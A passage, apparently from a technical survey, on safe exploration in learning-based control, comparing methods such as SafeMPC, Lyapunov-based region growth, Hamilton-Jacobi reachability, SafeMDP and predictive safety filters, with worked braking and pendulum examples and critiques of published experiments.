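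The starting set has to contain the true state at every step. If the sensor errors are independent and Gaussian, no fixed margin can ensure this forever. With 20 readings a second, an error larger than four standard deviations occurs four or five times an hour. Engineers therefore need a sensor with a known maximum error, or a margin that accounts for the length of the operation.

A larger starting set also does not correct errors in the learned model. The confidence bound accounts for noise in the observed next state, but not for errors in the agent's record of the state and action that led to it. If the car misjudges its speed during a brake test, it assigns the result to the wrong speed.

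In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) allow the controller to use a state estimate whose maximum error is known. They state that the safety margins cover this error, but their safety condition has no term for it, so an engineer would have to work out how much margin to add.

Maiworm and colleagues describe the system by its last few outputs and inputs, which is enough for many machines, so they don't need to measure its full state. Their guarantee requires the prediction error to stay below a sufficiently small limit. With hard constraints, the guarantee covers only certain starting states, which in general engineers can find only by simulation.

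### Brakes that wear out

The guarantee that an old plan stays valid depends on the dynamics not having changed since the agent made it. In practice, they can change as parts wear, loads shift and roads get wet. SafeMPC's proof also leaves out random disturbances such as gusts of wind, because Koller et al. assume that the state and action fully determine the next state. Dubied et al. and Prajapat et al. allow disturbances with a known maximum size.

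Slow change is especially dangerous for a Gaussian process because its variance depends on where the agent has measured, not when. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, call this the stale data problem. Suppose the car tested its brakes many times when they were new, and its model gives a deceleration of 5 m/s² with an error of at most 0.05. A year later, the worn brakes deliver 4 m/s². At 12 m/s and 16 m from the wall, the agent calculates that it needs at most 14.5 m to stop. It actually needs 18 m, so it hits the wall at 4 m/s.

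Iten and colleagues extend the confidence bound to drifting dynamics by adding a term:

|fₙ(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z) + ξ · (total change in f over the episodes still in the data).

Here fₙ is the true dynamics in episode n, and the total change is the sum of the RKHS norms of the differences between the dynamics in successive episodes. The multiplier ξ grows with the number of episodes and the information gain. The agent can limit the new term by deleting all its data at regular intervals or by keeping only data from the most recent episodes. On a simulated pendulum whose motor suddenly weakened, agents using either method recovered their performance, while an agent that kept all its data did not.

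The experiment measured reward and did not impose safety constraints. The bound would be hard to use for return plans. For ten episodes, a noise variance of 0.01, a kernel variance of 1 and a modest information gain of 5, the published formula gives a ξ of about 1,400. If the dynamics change by only 0.01 per episode, the extra term is 140 m/s², and no braking plan could pass a check with that much uncertainty.

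Deleting old data is still sensible, but it makes σ larger, so the agent has to avoid actions it could previously verify and approach them again in small steps. The backup controller may also need rechecking, since its guarantee was based on the old dynamics. Gradual wear hardly matters within one return plan, which lasts seconds, but a sudden change, such as a patch of ice, can invalidate the plan while the car is carrying it out.

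### A safe region known in advance

In the pendulum experiments, Koller and colleagues used the true dynamics to derive the safe region, a cautious approximation of the set of states from which the backup controller brings the pendulum upright. The experiments therefore test exploration when a valid region is already known, and they do not show that an engineer could have found one for an unfamiliar machine. Koller and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 paper that suitable regions and controllers are difficult to find in general.

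Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, remove the need for a backup controller. Their safety filter uses a control barrier function to check each action against the learned model. When the model is so uncertain that no action passes, the filter collects more data instead of switching to a backup, as most methods would. It uses the barrier function to choose actions whose results will help to keep the system safe. They prove that this is safe even if the agent starts with no prior model of the dynamics. The engineer still has to supply the barrier function, which requires some knowledge of which states the system can avoid, but doesn't need to supply a controller that avoids them.

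### Finishing the calculation in time

The proof assumes that planning takes no time. In the first example, the car had a metre to spare, which it covers in less than a tenth of a second at 12 m/s. If its computer starts braking a tenth of a second late and the brakes are at their weakest, the car hits the wall.

The stored plan keeps the agent safe when planning is slow. If the solver has not finished when the next command is due, the controller can follow the stored plan, just as it would if the solver had found no solution. A plan that arrives late has to start from the states the system could be in by then. If the solver is late every time, the agent never does anything except return.

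Koller and colleagues expected that a carefully optimised version of SafeMPC could run in real time, but they published no timings. Most of the computation goes into the Gaussian process's uncertainty along each candidate plan, which the solver recalculates many times per step. The sampling method of Prajapat and colleagues was about seven times too slow to control its pendulum in real time.

*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* reduces this cost by replacing the measurements with M fixed wave functions:

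| Operation | Exact process, N measurements | Approximation, M features |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one choice of kernel settings | N³ | M³ |
| Adding a measurement | N² | M² |
| One prediction | N | M |

The time per SafeMPC step hardly depended on how many measurements the agent started with, and the agent explored about as well as with the exact Gaussian process. The approximation saves time only when there are far more measurements than features. It needs more features when the model error is less smooth, so some runs took much longer than others.

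Maiworm and colleagues instead limit the number of measurements and delete the oldest when a new one arrives. They also update the required matrix factors from the previous step rather than recalculating them. Deleting old measurements can make the model lose what it learned about a region after the system leaves it.

Tonini and colleagues avoid planning several steps ahead because they think it may be too conservative. They use a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that a stabilising controller reduces at every step. An action is allowed only if it would reduce this measure even under the worst error the confidence bound permits. Finding the best such action is a convex problem, which a computer can solve quickly. However, the rule excludes moves that take the system further from its target before bringing it back, as the car's acceleration does. When no action meets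 the condition, the controller may relax it in exchange for a penalty, but the guarantee does not cover those steps.

Tonini and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system of three connected water tanks with one command per second. The levels stayed within their limits for about 2,000 seconds, whereas one level briefly fell below its minimum without the safety check. They report that an exact Gaussian process with 200 measurements took 66.5 seconds per query, which probably includes fitting the model, since a single prediction from so few points should be nearly instant. A sparse approximation took less than 0.03 seconds, but its nominal 95 percent intervals for one tank contained the true value only about 83 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the exact process. A model whose intervals are too narrow can approve plans that do not lead back to safety, so an approximation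 needs its own error bound before a controller can rely on it.

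## Where the safe region comes from and how it grows

Every return plan so far has ended in a safe region that someone supplied in advance. If a machine has a rest point, such as a hovering quadrotor or a pendulum balanced upright, engineers can usually construct a small region from an approximate model:

1. Linearize the model around the rest point.
2. Design a controller u = −Kx that stabilizes the linear model, where x is the deviation from the rest point. Standard methods compute K.
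3. Verify a set around the rest point in which the controller still works despite everything the linear model leaves out.

This works because linear models are accurate near the state around which engineers build them. For an upright pendulum, the linear model replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, which overstates the torque from gravity by 0.7 percent at 0.2 radians from upright and 19 percent at 1 radian.

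The third step is easy with one state variable. Suppose the dynamics are

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + g(xₜ),

and engineers know that the error g(x) is never larger than x². With the controller u = −0.7x, the next deviation is at most 0.5|x| + x², which is less than |x| whenever |x| is below 0.5. A system that starts within 0.5 of the rest point therefore gets closer at every step and never leaves, provided the motor can deliver commands of up to 0.35. Engineers might certify only |x| ≤ 0.4, in case the limit on g is slightly wrong.

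The agent can start learning in a region this small, but it can do little there. To enlarge the region, the agent has to replace the crude limit on g with a tighter one learned from data.

### Growing the region with a Lyapunov function

Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, grow the region and improve the controller at the same time. Like Tonini and colleagues, they use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a ball in a bowl. A level set contains every state with v(x) ≤ c. If v falls at every step from every state in the set, the system can never leave the set and eventually settles at the rest point. Control theorists call such a set a region of attraction.

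The agent does not know the true dynamics, so it requires v to fall under every model within the confidence bound. It also cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid in which no state is further than τ from a grid point. Let v̄(x) be the highest value v could take after one step from x. The test at each grid point is

v̄(x) < v(x) − [L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v] τ.

The last term is a margin that covers the states between grid points. L_v, L_f and L_π limit how fast v, the dynamics and the policy can change from one state to another. At a state within τ of a grid point, the policy's action differs from the action at the grid point by at most L_π τ. The next state therefore differs by at most L_f (L_π + 1) τ, and v at the next state by at most L_v L_f (L_π + 1) τ. The current value v(x) can also differ by up to L_v τ. If v falls at the grid point by more than the sum of these two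 differences in v, it also falls at every state within τ of it.

In the one-variable example, let v be the distance |x|. The theory requires a smooth function, but |x| makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose L_f is 2 and τ is 0.01, which makes the margin 0.044. At x = 0.6, the model predicts a next state of 0.30 with an error of at most 0.20. The worst case is 0.50, a fall of 0.10, which exceeds the margin, so the point passes. At x = 0.8, the model predicts 0.40 with an error of at most 0.38. The worst case is 0.78, a fall of only 0.02, so the point fails. More data near 0.8 would help. So would a finer grid, since τ = 0.004 cuts the margin to 0.018, which is less than the fall of 0.02.

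The verified region is the largest level set in which every grid point passes. If all points up to 0.7 pass and the point at 0.8 fails, a pass at 0.9 doesn't enlarge the region, because the level set that reaches 0.9 also contains 0.8.

The test can never pass within 0.044 of the rest point, because the next distance would have to be negative. In their analysis, Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that v falls under the initial policy in the initial region, so engineers have to verify that region by other means.

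Each round of the algorithm then has five steps:

1. Adjust the policy to lower its expected cost, with a penalty wherever v might not fall enough.
2. Find the largest level set that passes the test under the new policy.
3. List the state-action pairs in that set whose next state stays in the set under every permitted model.
4. Choose the pair about which the model is least certain, bring the system to that state and take the action.
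5. Add the measurement to the Gaussian process.

An exploratory action only has to keep the system in the region, where the current policy can take over as the backup controller. It does not have to reduce v. With a region of |x| ≤ 0.7 and an error of at most 0.20, the agent at x = 0.6 may try any command between −1.22 and −0.22, while its policy would choose −0.42. If a policy update makes the region smaller, the agent can go back to the previous policy.

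Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. As with SafeMPC's pendulum, the prior model assumed too low a mass, so the initial policy pushed too gently and was stable only in a small region. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements, the verified region was much larger and lay inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. They fixed β at 2, as in the SafeMPC experiments. They acknowledge that this makes a decrease in v highly probable at each state separately, which is weaker than the joint guarantee in their theorem.

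The grid makes the method hard to use on systems with many state variables. With 1,000 points per axis, a pendulum with two state variables needs a million points and a quadrotor with twelve needs 10³⁶. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a fine grid only where necessary. They also point out that the check need not run in real time, because the agent can safely keep using its last verified policy while the check runs.

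Step 4 is also a problem because it assumes that the agent can reach any state in the region. A simulator can be reset to that state, but on a real machine someone would have to put the pendulum there. The published algorithm uses the backup policy to drive the system to the chosen state, which is odd because that policy steers towards the rest point. SafeMPC doesn't need resets because it plans from the system's current state.

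### A game against the worst disturbance

A Lyapunov function fixes the shape of the safe region in advance, and an unsuitable function leaves out many safe states. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) instead compute the largest safe region that the constraints and the model allow. They also object that contemporary work with Gaussian processes equated safety with stability and ignored constraints such as walls.

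Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance d, which represents everything the model leaves out and may take any value within a given bound. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest constraint violation, negative if x is itself a violation. The controller maximizes the lowest future value of l, and the disturbance minimizes it. V(x) is that lowest value when the game starts at x and both play optimally.

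The safe region is the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0. At each of them, the controller has an action that stops V from falling whatever the disturbance does:

maxᵤ min_d ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d) ≥ 0,

where f is now the rate at which the state changes. To find V, engineers solve a partial differential equation numerically on a grid of states.

For the car whose brakes deliver between 4 and 6 m/s², l is the distance to the wall, and the worst disturbance always holds braking to 4 m/s². V is then the distance left after full braking, d_wall − v²/8. At 20 m and 10 m/s, V is 7.5 m. A learning algorithm may take any action while V is positive, and the safe controller brakes fully when V reaches zero. If tests then show that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², V becomes d_wall − v²/10, and at 10 m/s the car may get 2.5 m closer to the wall before the safe controller takes over.

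Fisac and colleagues learn the bound on the disturbance d with a Gaussian process. At each state they use the interval that contains d with 95 percent probability, then solve the equation again with the new bounds. The 95 percent applies to each state separately, so the bound can easily be wrong somewhere in the region.

They show that the bound only has to hold at every state on one surface, V(x) = α, where α is between zero and the vehicle's current V. If the safe controller takes over at that surface, V never falls below α. Suppose the last 3 m before the wall are covered in gravel, where the car brakes badly, and the model does not include this. A safe controller that waits until V = 0 may let the car run onto the gravel and hit the wall. One that takes over at V = 5 stops the car at least 5 m from the wall, so it never reaches the gravel, where the model is wrong.

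The agent doesn't know in advance where the gravel is, and solving the equation again takes seconds or minutes, so between solutions it checks its predictions against measurements. After each measurement, it recalculates the probability λ that the disturbance at the current state is within the bound used to compute V. If λ drops below a threshold, the safe controller takes over, even in the middle of the safe region. For example, suppose the model expected a disturbance of zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², which gives a bound of ±0.98 m/s². If new measurements move the estimate to 0.8 m/s² and leave the standard deviation unchanged, λ falls from 95 to 64 percent.

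This check guarantees only that the safe action keeps V from falling at that moment with probability at least λ, but doesn't cover the next second. Fisac and colleagues also derive a stronger check, based on the probability that the bound holds on a whole surface. It was too slow to use in flight because the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once.

### The quadrotor flights

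Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on real quadrotors that learned to follow a changing target height in a room 2.8 m high. The model had two state variables, height and vertical speed, and a separate controller kept the aircraft level. The safety analysis treated the aircraft as a point mass, according to the overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017).

In the first flight, the quadrotor started in mid-air with all the learning algorithm's parameters at zero, so the algorithm turned the motors off. The quadrotor fell until it reached the edge of the safe region, where the safe controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the algorithm could climb towards its target unaided, and after about 60 it was roughly following the target, all without crashing. The interventions slowed learning because the algorithm learned little about its own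 commands while the safe controller was overriding them.

The second flight started with a cautious bound of ±1.5 m/s² on the disturbance. After 10 seconds of data, the aircraft spent about two seconds computing its first learned bound. This bound was too narrow, so the new safe region was too large and would have let the quadrotor fly in ways the real dynamics did not support. But measurements kept landing near the edge of the bound, λ dropped, and the safe controller repeatedly stopped the quadrotor from following the target down to the floor. A third region, based on 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size, and the controller did not intervene again for lack of confidence.

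A region computed this way can therefore be wrong for a while. The Lyapunov method rules this out with probability 1 − δ if it uses the theoretical β. However, the method of Fisac and colleagues has an online check as a defence when an assumption fails. In their third experiment, they switched on a fan near the floor about 45 seconds into the flight, which the bound of ±2 m/s² did not allow for. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground several times. With it, the quadrotor detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow, and it did so again when the target next went low. They show one flight with the check and one without, which is enough to demonstrate the mechanism but not to estimate how often it works.

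Solving the equation on a grid limits this approach to small systems. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai cite a computation that took three days for four state variables, and call exact solutions intractable above five. They also object that the disturbance in the earlier framework cannot depend on the action, which is unrealistic for a robot arm because an error in the assumed mass matters more the harder the motors push.

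Their alternative is to train a safety policy in simulation for many possible masses and inertias. On the robot, the agent simulates this policy from its current state under the parameters it still considers possible, and hands control to the policy if the simulation comes too close to violating any constraint. This scaled to a simulated quadrotor with eight state variables and a three-link arm with six. But the policy only approximates the best response, so the proof no longer applies, and they did not test it on hardware.

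### Safe, reachable and returnable

When there are finitely many states, an algorithm can check every route. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) does this for a rover on unknown terrain. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, is told where each move leads and has to learn only which moves are safe, so it would not help a car if the effect of braking were unknown.

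Each state has an unknown safety value, which must stay above a threshold. The algorithm models it with a Gaussian process and adds a state to the region only if it passes three tests:

- **Safe.** The lower confidence bound at some state already in the region, minus the most the value could drop over the distance between them, is above the threshold.
- **Reachable.** One move leads there from the current region.
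- **Returnable.** A path leads back to the current region through states that the algorithm has judged safe.

SafeMDP then identifies the states where a favourable measurement could enlarge the region. It takes the shortest safe path to the one it is least certain about and measures there. Such a path always exists because the agent can safely reach every state in the region and return from it, so SafeMDP needs no resets.

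Turchetta and colleagues simulated the rover on a 120 m by 70 m map of Mars, divided into squares of one metre. The real rover can climb 30 degrees, and they set the limit at 25. A hill stood in one corner and a crater in another. They ran five explorers for 525 measurements or until the first unsafe move:

| Explorer | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area |
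| SafeMDP without the preference for states that could enlarge the region | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
| Safety test only, no return test | Quickly got stuck |
| Return test only, no safety test | Drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The return test ruled out nothing by itself because the motion model assumed flat ground, where the agent can reach every square from any other. Moldovan and Abbeel had required a way back on similar terrain, but their method solved a large optimization problem at every step. SafeMDP needs much less computation because it determines which moves are safe separately from where they lead.

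The experiment also used β = 2, and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the Gaussian process's settings to get both safety and useful exploration on such a coarse grid. They could do this because they had the map, but a rover on unmapped ground would have to get the settings right the first time.

### Regions on the far side of danger

Suppose a second plain lies beyond a ravine, and every route to it includes a slope that would destroy the rover. Even if the rover can infer from nearby heights that the far plain is safe, it cannot get there by safe moves, however much data it collects.

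With all the methods in this section, the agent can't reach a safe region that unsafe states separate from its own. Turchetta and colleagues state that surrounding unsafe states bound the safe region. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a Lyapunov function whose level sets are all connected, so the result can't include a separate region. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability solves for the whole grid at once, so it can mark several separate regions as safe, but the vehicle can't travel between them and gets no measurements from the regions it isn't in.

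Some limits on the safe region disappear with more data. A car may be confined to low speeds only because it doesn't yet have enough data to verify its brakes at higher ones. From inside the region, the agent may be unable to tell whether the states beyond the edge are dangerous or merely unverified.

The return test also limits exploration. A rover might be able to drive safely forever on a flat crater floor, but if it couldn't climb back out, SafeMDP would keep it from entering, because SafeMDP requires a way back to where the rover started. A method that requires only a safe future would allow it. I think the stricter rule is usually right early in learning, since engineers have checked only the first region, but it can rule out most of the area to explore.

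To get past these limits, the agent has to start again from a second safe region. Operators can carry the rover across the ravine, or engineers can verify the new region from a model. In both cases, the knowledge that the region is safe has to come from outside the agent's own safe experience.

### Exploration as an equilibrium

A better model makes the safe region larger, and a larger region supplies data that improve the model. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, define the goal of safe exploration as the point where neither can improve the other further.

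They represent the model as a list. For each state and action, it contains every next state that is still possible. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs from which the constraints hold and every possible next state has at least one action in the zone. Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the largest feasible zone under the current model.
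2. Try every state-action pair in the zone, record where it leads, and delete every next state elsewhere that is no longer possible.

SEE relies on a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics to delete possibilities outside the zone. If the agent has seen where one action leads, a similar action from a similar state must lead somewhere nearby, so SEE can delete any outcome further away. Yang and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary, because the largest zone under a given model can grow only if the agent rules out possibilities outside it, and all the agent's data come from inside.

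The safe region provably never shrinks, the list of possibilities never grows, and with finitely many states and actions the process reaches an equilibrium in finitely many rounds. Finding every deletion that L allows is equivalent to a problem with no known efficient algorithm. In practice, SEE compares possibilities in pairs, which is safe but may leave some removable ones on the list.

The theory assumes that the dynamics are noise-free, that the initial list contains the true value everywhere, and that L is at least as large as the true constant. The agent must also be able to start from any state it chooses, so the method again requires resets. Yang and colleagues note that exploration will probably stay in the connected part of the zone where it began, and that the agent would have to start again inside any other part to explore it.

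SEE violated no constraints in three small simulations. On a double integrator (an object on a line whose acceleration the agent controls), it took 8 rounds to find the entire zone that would be feasible under perfect knowledge. It found 96 percent of the corresponding zone in 10 rounds for a vehicle steering around an obstacle at constant speed, and 52 percent in 14 rounds for a pendulum. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rest of the pendulum's zone may be impossible to verify from inside, or that the pairwise shortcut may have missed it, but do not establish which.

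These results depend heavily on L. For the double integrator, the true constant is 1.73:

| L given to the algorithm | Rounds | Share of the full zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |

The coarse grid probably explains the sudden collapse. Neighbouring states are one unit apart, so with L = 2 the agent can infer only that the next state is within 2 units of where its neighbour led. The initial model was already accurate to within 2 units, so this bound rules out almost nothing more. On the double integrator, SEE also needed an initial model that was exact in a small area around the rest point. Without that area, it found 0.04 percent of the zone.

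Yang and colleagues advise engineers to start with a high L and lower it until the result is reasonable, but never below the true value. On a real machine, an engineer can't tell what the true value is, and every reduction makes the region look better. Fiedler and colleagues found the same difficulty with the norm bound B. Yang and colleagues also propose estimating L from recorded data, but the estimate can miss a sharp change in a part of the state space that the data doesn't cover.

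Yang and colleagues present their analysis as the first to establish how large a region safe exploration can reach. Turchetta and colleagues had already proved such a result for systems whose motion is known but whose safety value is not, and Berkenkamp and colleagues had proved one for the level sets of a given Lyapunov function. SEE requires neither known motion nor a Lyapunov function, so its analysis is more general. However, the algorithm is harder to scale because the time for its deletion step grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest using neural networks for larger systems, but they have not tested this, and a network that wrongly deleted the true next state would invalidate the safety proof.

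## Using one model to choose actions and another to verify them

Neural networks can model machines that are too complex for an exact Gaussian process, but nobody can prove an action safe using a model with no known error bound. An agent can still use such a network as its performance model, which predicts how much reward each plan would earn and needs no error bound. A separate safety model, which can be much cruder but must have an error bound, alone determines which plans the agent may follow.

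Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, developed this idea for MPC. They describe the machine with a linear model plus an error,

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + g(xₜ, uₜ),

where A and B are fixed matrices and g is whatever the linear model leaves out. Engineers have to supply a bounded set W that contains g at every permitted state and action. For each candidate sequence of commands, the controller makes two predictions from the measured state:

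- The safety model predicts x̄ₜ₊₁ = Ax̄ₜ + Buₜ. The controller surrounds this path with a tube wide enough for any errors in W. The whole tube must satisfy the constraints and end in a safe region.
- The performance model predicts x̃ₜ₊₁ = Ax̃ₜ + Buₜ + O(x̃ₜ, uₜ), where O is a correction that the controller learns from data. This path determines the cost.

Both models receive the same commands. Among the sequences that pass the safety check, the controller picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

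### Why safety survives a bad learned model

The learned correction affects only how the controller ranks the permitted plans. In the one-variable system used earlier to illustrate tubes, xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + eₜ, the error is at most 0.05 and x must not exceed 1. Suppose the agent's reward rises as x approaches 1, and its learned correction is badly wrong, at −0.5 per step. Using the performance model alone, the controller would choose a command 0.5 too high and push x to about 1.5. But it may choose only commands for which the safety model predicts a next state of at most 0.95, so the true state cannot exceed 1.

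Aswani and colleagues also prove that if the planning problem has a solution at one step, it has one at the next. SafeMPC lacks this property and relies on a stored plan instead. In Aswani and colleagues' method, A, B and W never change, so engineers can construct a safe region that the system cannot leave under any error in W. The rest of the old plan, followed by one step of the backup controller, is therefore always a valid new plan.

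This guarantee involves no failure probability δ, but it depends entirely on W. Aswani and colleagues don't consider the assumption restrictive, because any continuous error is bounded on a bounded region. That argument shows that some W exists but doesn't give the numerical values the controller needs. They suggest estimating W from the errors left over after fitting the linear model, but those errors come only from states where engineers already have data. If W is very large, there may be no safe region that meets the conditions.

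### Why the constraints stay on the cruder model

Verifying plans with the linear model can make sense even when the learned model is better overall, because the learned model can have the larger worst-case error. Suppose the linear model is off by at most 0.05, and the learned correction is at most 0.03 in either direction. If the correction is +0.03 when the true error is −0.05, the learned model is off by 0.08. A planner that applied worst-case bounds to the learned model would have to allow for this. In the one-variable example with feedback, the half-width of the tube would approach 0.16 instead of 0.10.

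That argument assumes engineers know only the maximum size of the learned correction. A Gaussian process has an error bound that shrinks as data accumulate and can eventually drop below 0.05. Aswani and colleagues deliberately give up this benefit so that a bad model update can never loosen the constraints. As a result, accurate updates can't loosen them either. If W allows for brakes that deliver only 4 m/s², the car has to keep the same distance from the wall even after its brakes deliver 5 m/s² in a thousand tests.

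With enough data from across the operating region, the commands provably converge to those of a controller that calculates the cost with the true dynamics. The safety margins remain even in this limit, so more data cannot recover any performance lost to them.

For the correction O, one of their suggestions is a weighted average of past errors,

O(z) = Σ κᵢYᵢ / (λ + Σ κᵢ),

where Yᵢ is the error observed at input i, and the weight κᵢ falls to zero when that input is too far from z. The positive constant λ pulls the average towards zero. Far from all data every weight is zero, so the performance model falls back on the linear one. If W is convex and contains zero, the average can never leave W. The constraints hold without this property, but it helps to show that the system settles close to its target.

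### Buildings, a quadrotor and a jet engine

Aswani and colleagues report energy savings in two heating and cooling systems at Berkeley. In a single room, their controller used up to 30 percent less energy on warm days and up to 70 percent less on cooler days than the existing thermostat control. It used thermostat readings to estimate how much heat came from people, equipment and sunlight. In a seven-storey building, a variant of the method saved an average of 1.5 megawatt-hours a day. These tests show that the learned model can improve performance, but they provide little evidence about safety, because overheating an office is a much less serious failure than a crash.

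The quadrotor tests are more relevant. The quadrotor learned corrections to A and B in flight, overshot its targets less than with ordinary linear MPC, and handled the disturbed air close to the ground. It also caught ping-pong balls thrown by a person. In some flights, the experimenters deliberately made the learning algorithm unstable so that it would learn a wrong model, and the controller still kept the quadrotor from hitting the ground.

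In a simulation of a jet engine compressor, the method reached the operating point faster than linear MPC and performed as well as MPC with the true nonlinear equations. It took 0.9 seconds to compute each step, compared with 0.3 for linear MPC and 0.4 for nonlinear MPC. W came from the true equations plus a margin chosen by judgement, so the simulation did not test whether engineers could find W for an unfamiliar machine.

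### Two plans that share their first action

If the safety and performance predictions share a single sequence of commands, they have to cover the same number of steps. Koller and colleagues argue that they need different horizons. A racing driver must look much further ahead to predict how steering before a bend will affect the speed after it than to check whether an emergency stop is still possible. SafeMPC's ellipsoids would become too large to be useful over that longer horizon.

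Their 2019 version of SafeMPC therefore plans two trajectories at once. A return plan of T steps uses the ellipsoids and has to end in the safe region. A performance trajectory of H steps uses a Gaussian approximation and carries no guarantee. Both must start with the same action but may then differ. For the car 30 m from the wall, the return plan might be to accelerate for one second and then brake fully, while the performance trajectory might be to accelerate for one second, coast, and brake gently near the destination. The agent carries out only the shared first action, then plans again.

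Both trajectories use the same Gaussian process, so the safety margins shrink as the agent learns, whereas those in Aswani and colleagues' method do not. However, this makes safety depend on a learned model and its confidence bound.

The second trajectory helped even when the agent's only aim was to learn the dynamics. On the simulated pendulum, the agent gathered more information with a five-step performance trajectory than without one, except when the return horizon was one step.

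Koller and colleagues then had the agent move a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it from position −2 to 2.6, on a rail that ended at 3.0, without letting the pole drop to the horizontal. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the agent updated its model after each run. They did eight runs in sequence and repeated the sequence six times. A comparison method replaced the return plan with approximate probabilistic constraints on the performance trajectory.

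| Performance horizon H | Failed runs, no return plan | Cost, no return plan | Failed runs, two-step return plan | Cost, two-step return plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 281.88 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164.26 | 0% | 661.04 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153.16 | 0% | 163.42 |

The percentages correspond to 42, 5 and 9 failures in 48 runs. Koller and colleagues attribute the failures at a horizon of 5 to the planner not predicting the later consequences of its actions. At a horizon of 15, the solver sometimes found no solution, and the agent had no stored plan to fall back on. With the return plan, the agent had no failures at any horizon, though 48 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent.

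The cost is the cart's squared distance from its goal, added up over the last run of each sequence. The return plan made this cost far higher at short horizons, but only 7 percent higher at H = 15. The published formula multiplies the squared distance by 0.1, but the table appears to omit this factor. With it, a cart that never moved would have a cost of about 108, which is lower than every entry in the table. Without it, the cost of standing still is about 1,080, so the safe agent with H = 5 probably did little better than stay where it started.

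The costs are averaged over successful runs only, which favours the method that crashed. Each final-run average covers at most six runs, and probably far fewer at H = 5 without the return plan.

The performance trajectory was as important for the task as the return plan was for safety. When Koller and colleagues removed it and calculated the cost from the centres of the ellipsoids, the agent found no reasonable strategy with any return horizon from one to four steps. Longer return plans did not always help. With three or four steps, performance varied between runs, perhaps because the agent attempted more aggressive manoeuvres and then had to recover from them.

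As in their pendulum experiments, they fixed β at 2 and designed the backup controller using the true dynamics, so the results do not test the formal guarantee.

### A filter for any learner

SafeMPC builds the safety check into the agent's planner. A safety filter instead checks each action the learner proposes, without changing the learner. Fisac and colleagues used such a filter on their quadrotors, but it required a safe region computed in advance on a grid.

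Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, replace the grid with a planning problem. If the learner proposes the action u_L, the filter solves

minimise ‖u_L − u‖, subject to a return plan that begins with u.

If u_L has a return plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that restores a return plan. Suppose the learner proposes accelerating at 3 m/s² for one second when the car is 30 m from the wall. With brakes that might deliver only 4 m/s², the strongest acceleration that still leaves room to stop is 2.28 m/s², so the filter applies that. When the filter finds no new plan, it follows its previous one, as SafeMPC does.

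The filter does not depend on how the learner works, so the learner could be a neural network, an algorithm that treats the reward as a black box, or a person learning to drive. The filter also doesn't need to perform the task well, which usually makes it easier to design than a good policy.

Wabersich and Zeilinger also use the filter's solutions to enlarge the safe region. When the planning problem is convex, any state between states with a return plan has one too, so the filter can add all these states to the region where later plans may end. They simulated a weight on a spring, using a model whose physical parameters were 20 percent wrong. To gather informative data, the learner sent commands that mixed two sine waves. Without the filter, these commands would have broken a constraint within the first few steps. The filter changed them only near the edge of the safe region. In a second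 run, the region where plans could end began small and covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) extends the filter to nonlinear models fitted to data. A return plan may pass through poorly known states only if the model's possible error there stays within limits set in advance. This lets the agent enter unfamiliar areas cautiously instead of avoiding them.

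Such filters can fail abruptly. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even a minor deviation from the model's assumptions can put the system in a state from which the planning problem has no solution. They add a second problem that permits constraint violations at a penalty and therefore always has a solution. Its commands steer the system back towards states where the original filter works, but cannot undo a violation that has already happened. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated the method in simulation.

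### The agent that gets stuck

Koller and colleagues object that the safe action nearest to the learner's choice may be useless for the task. In their example, an agent on the integers can move one place left or right, or stay where it is. It would receive a reward of 2 per step at −1, a reward of 1 per step at +1, and no reward anywhere else. Only 0 and the positive integers are safe positions.

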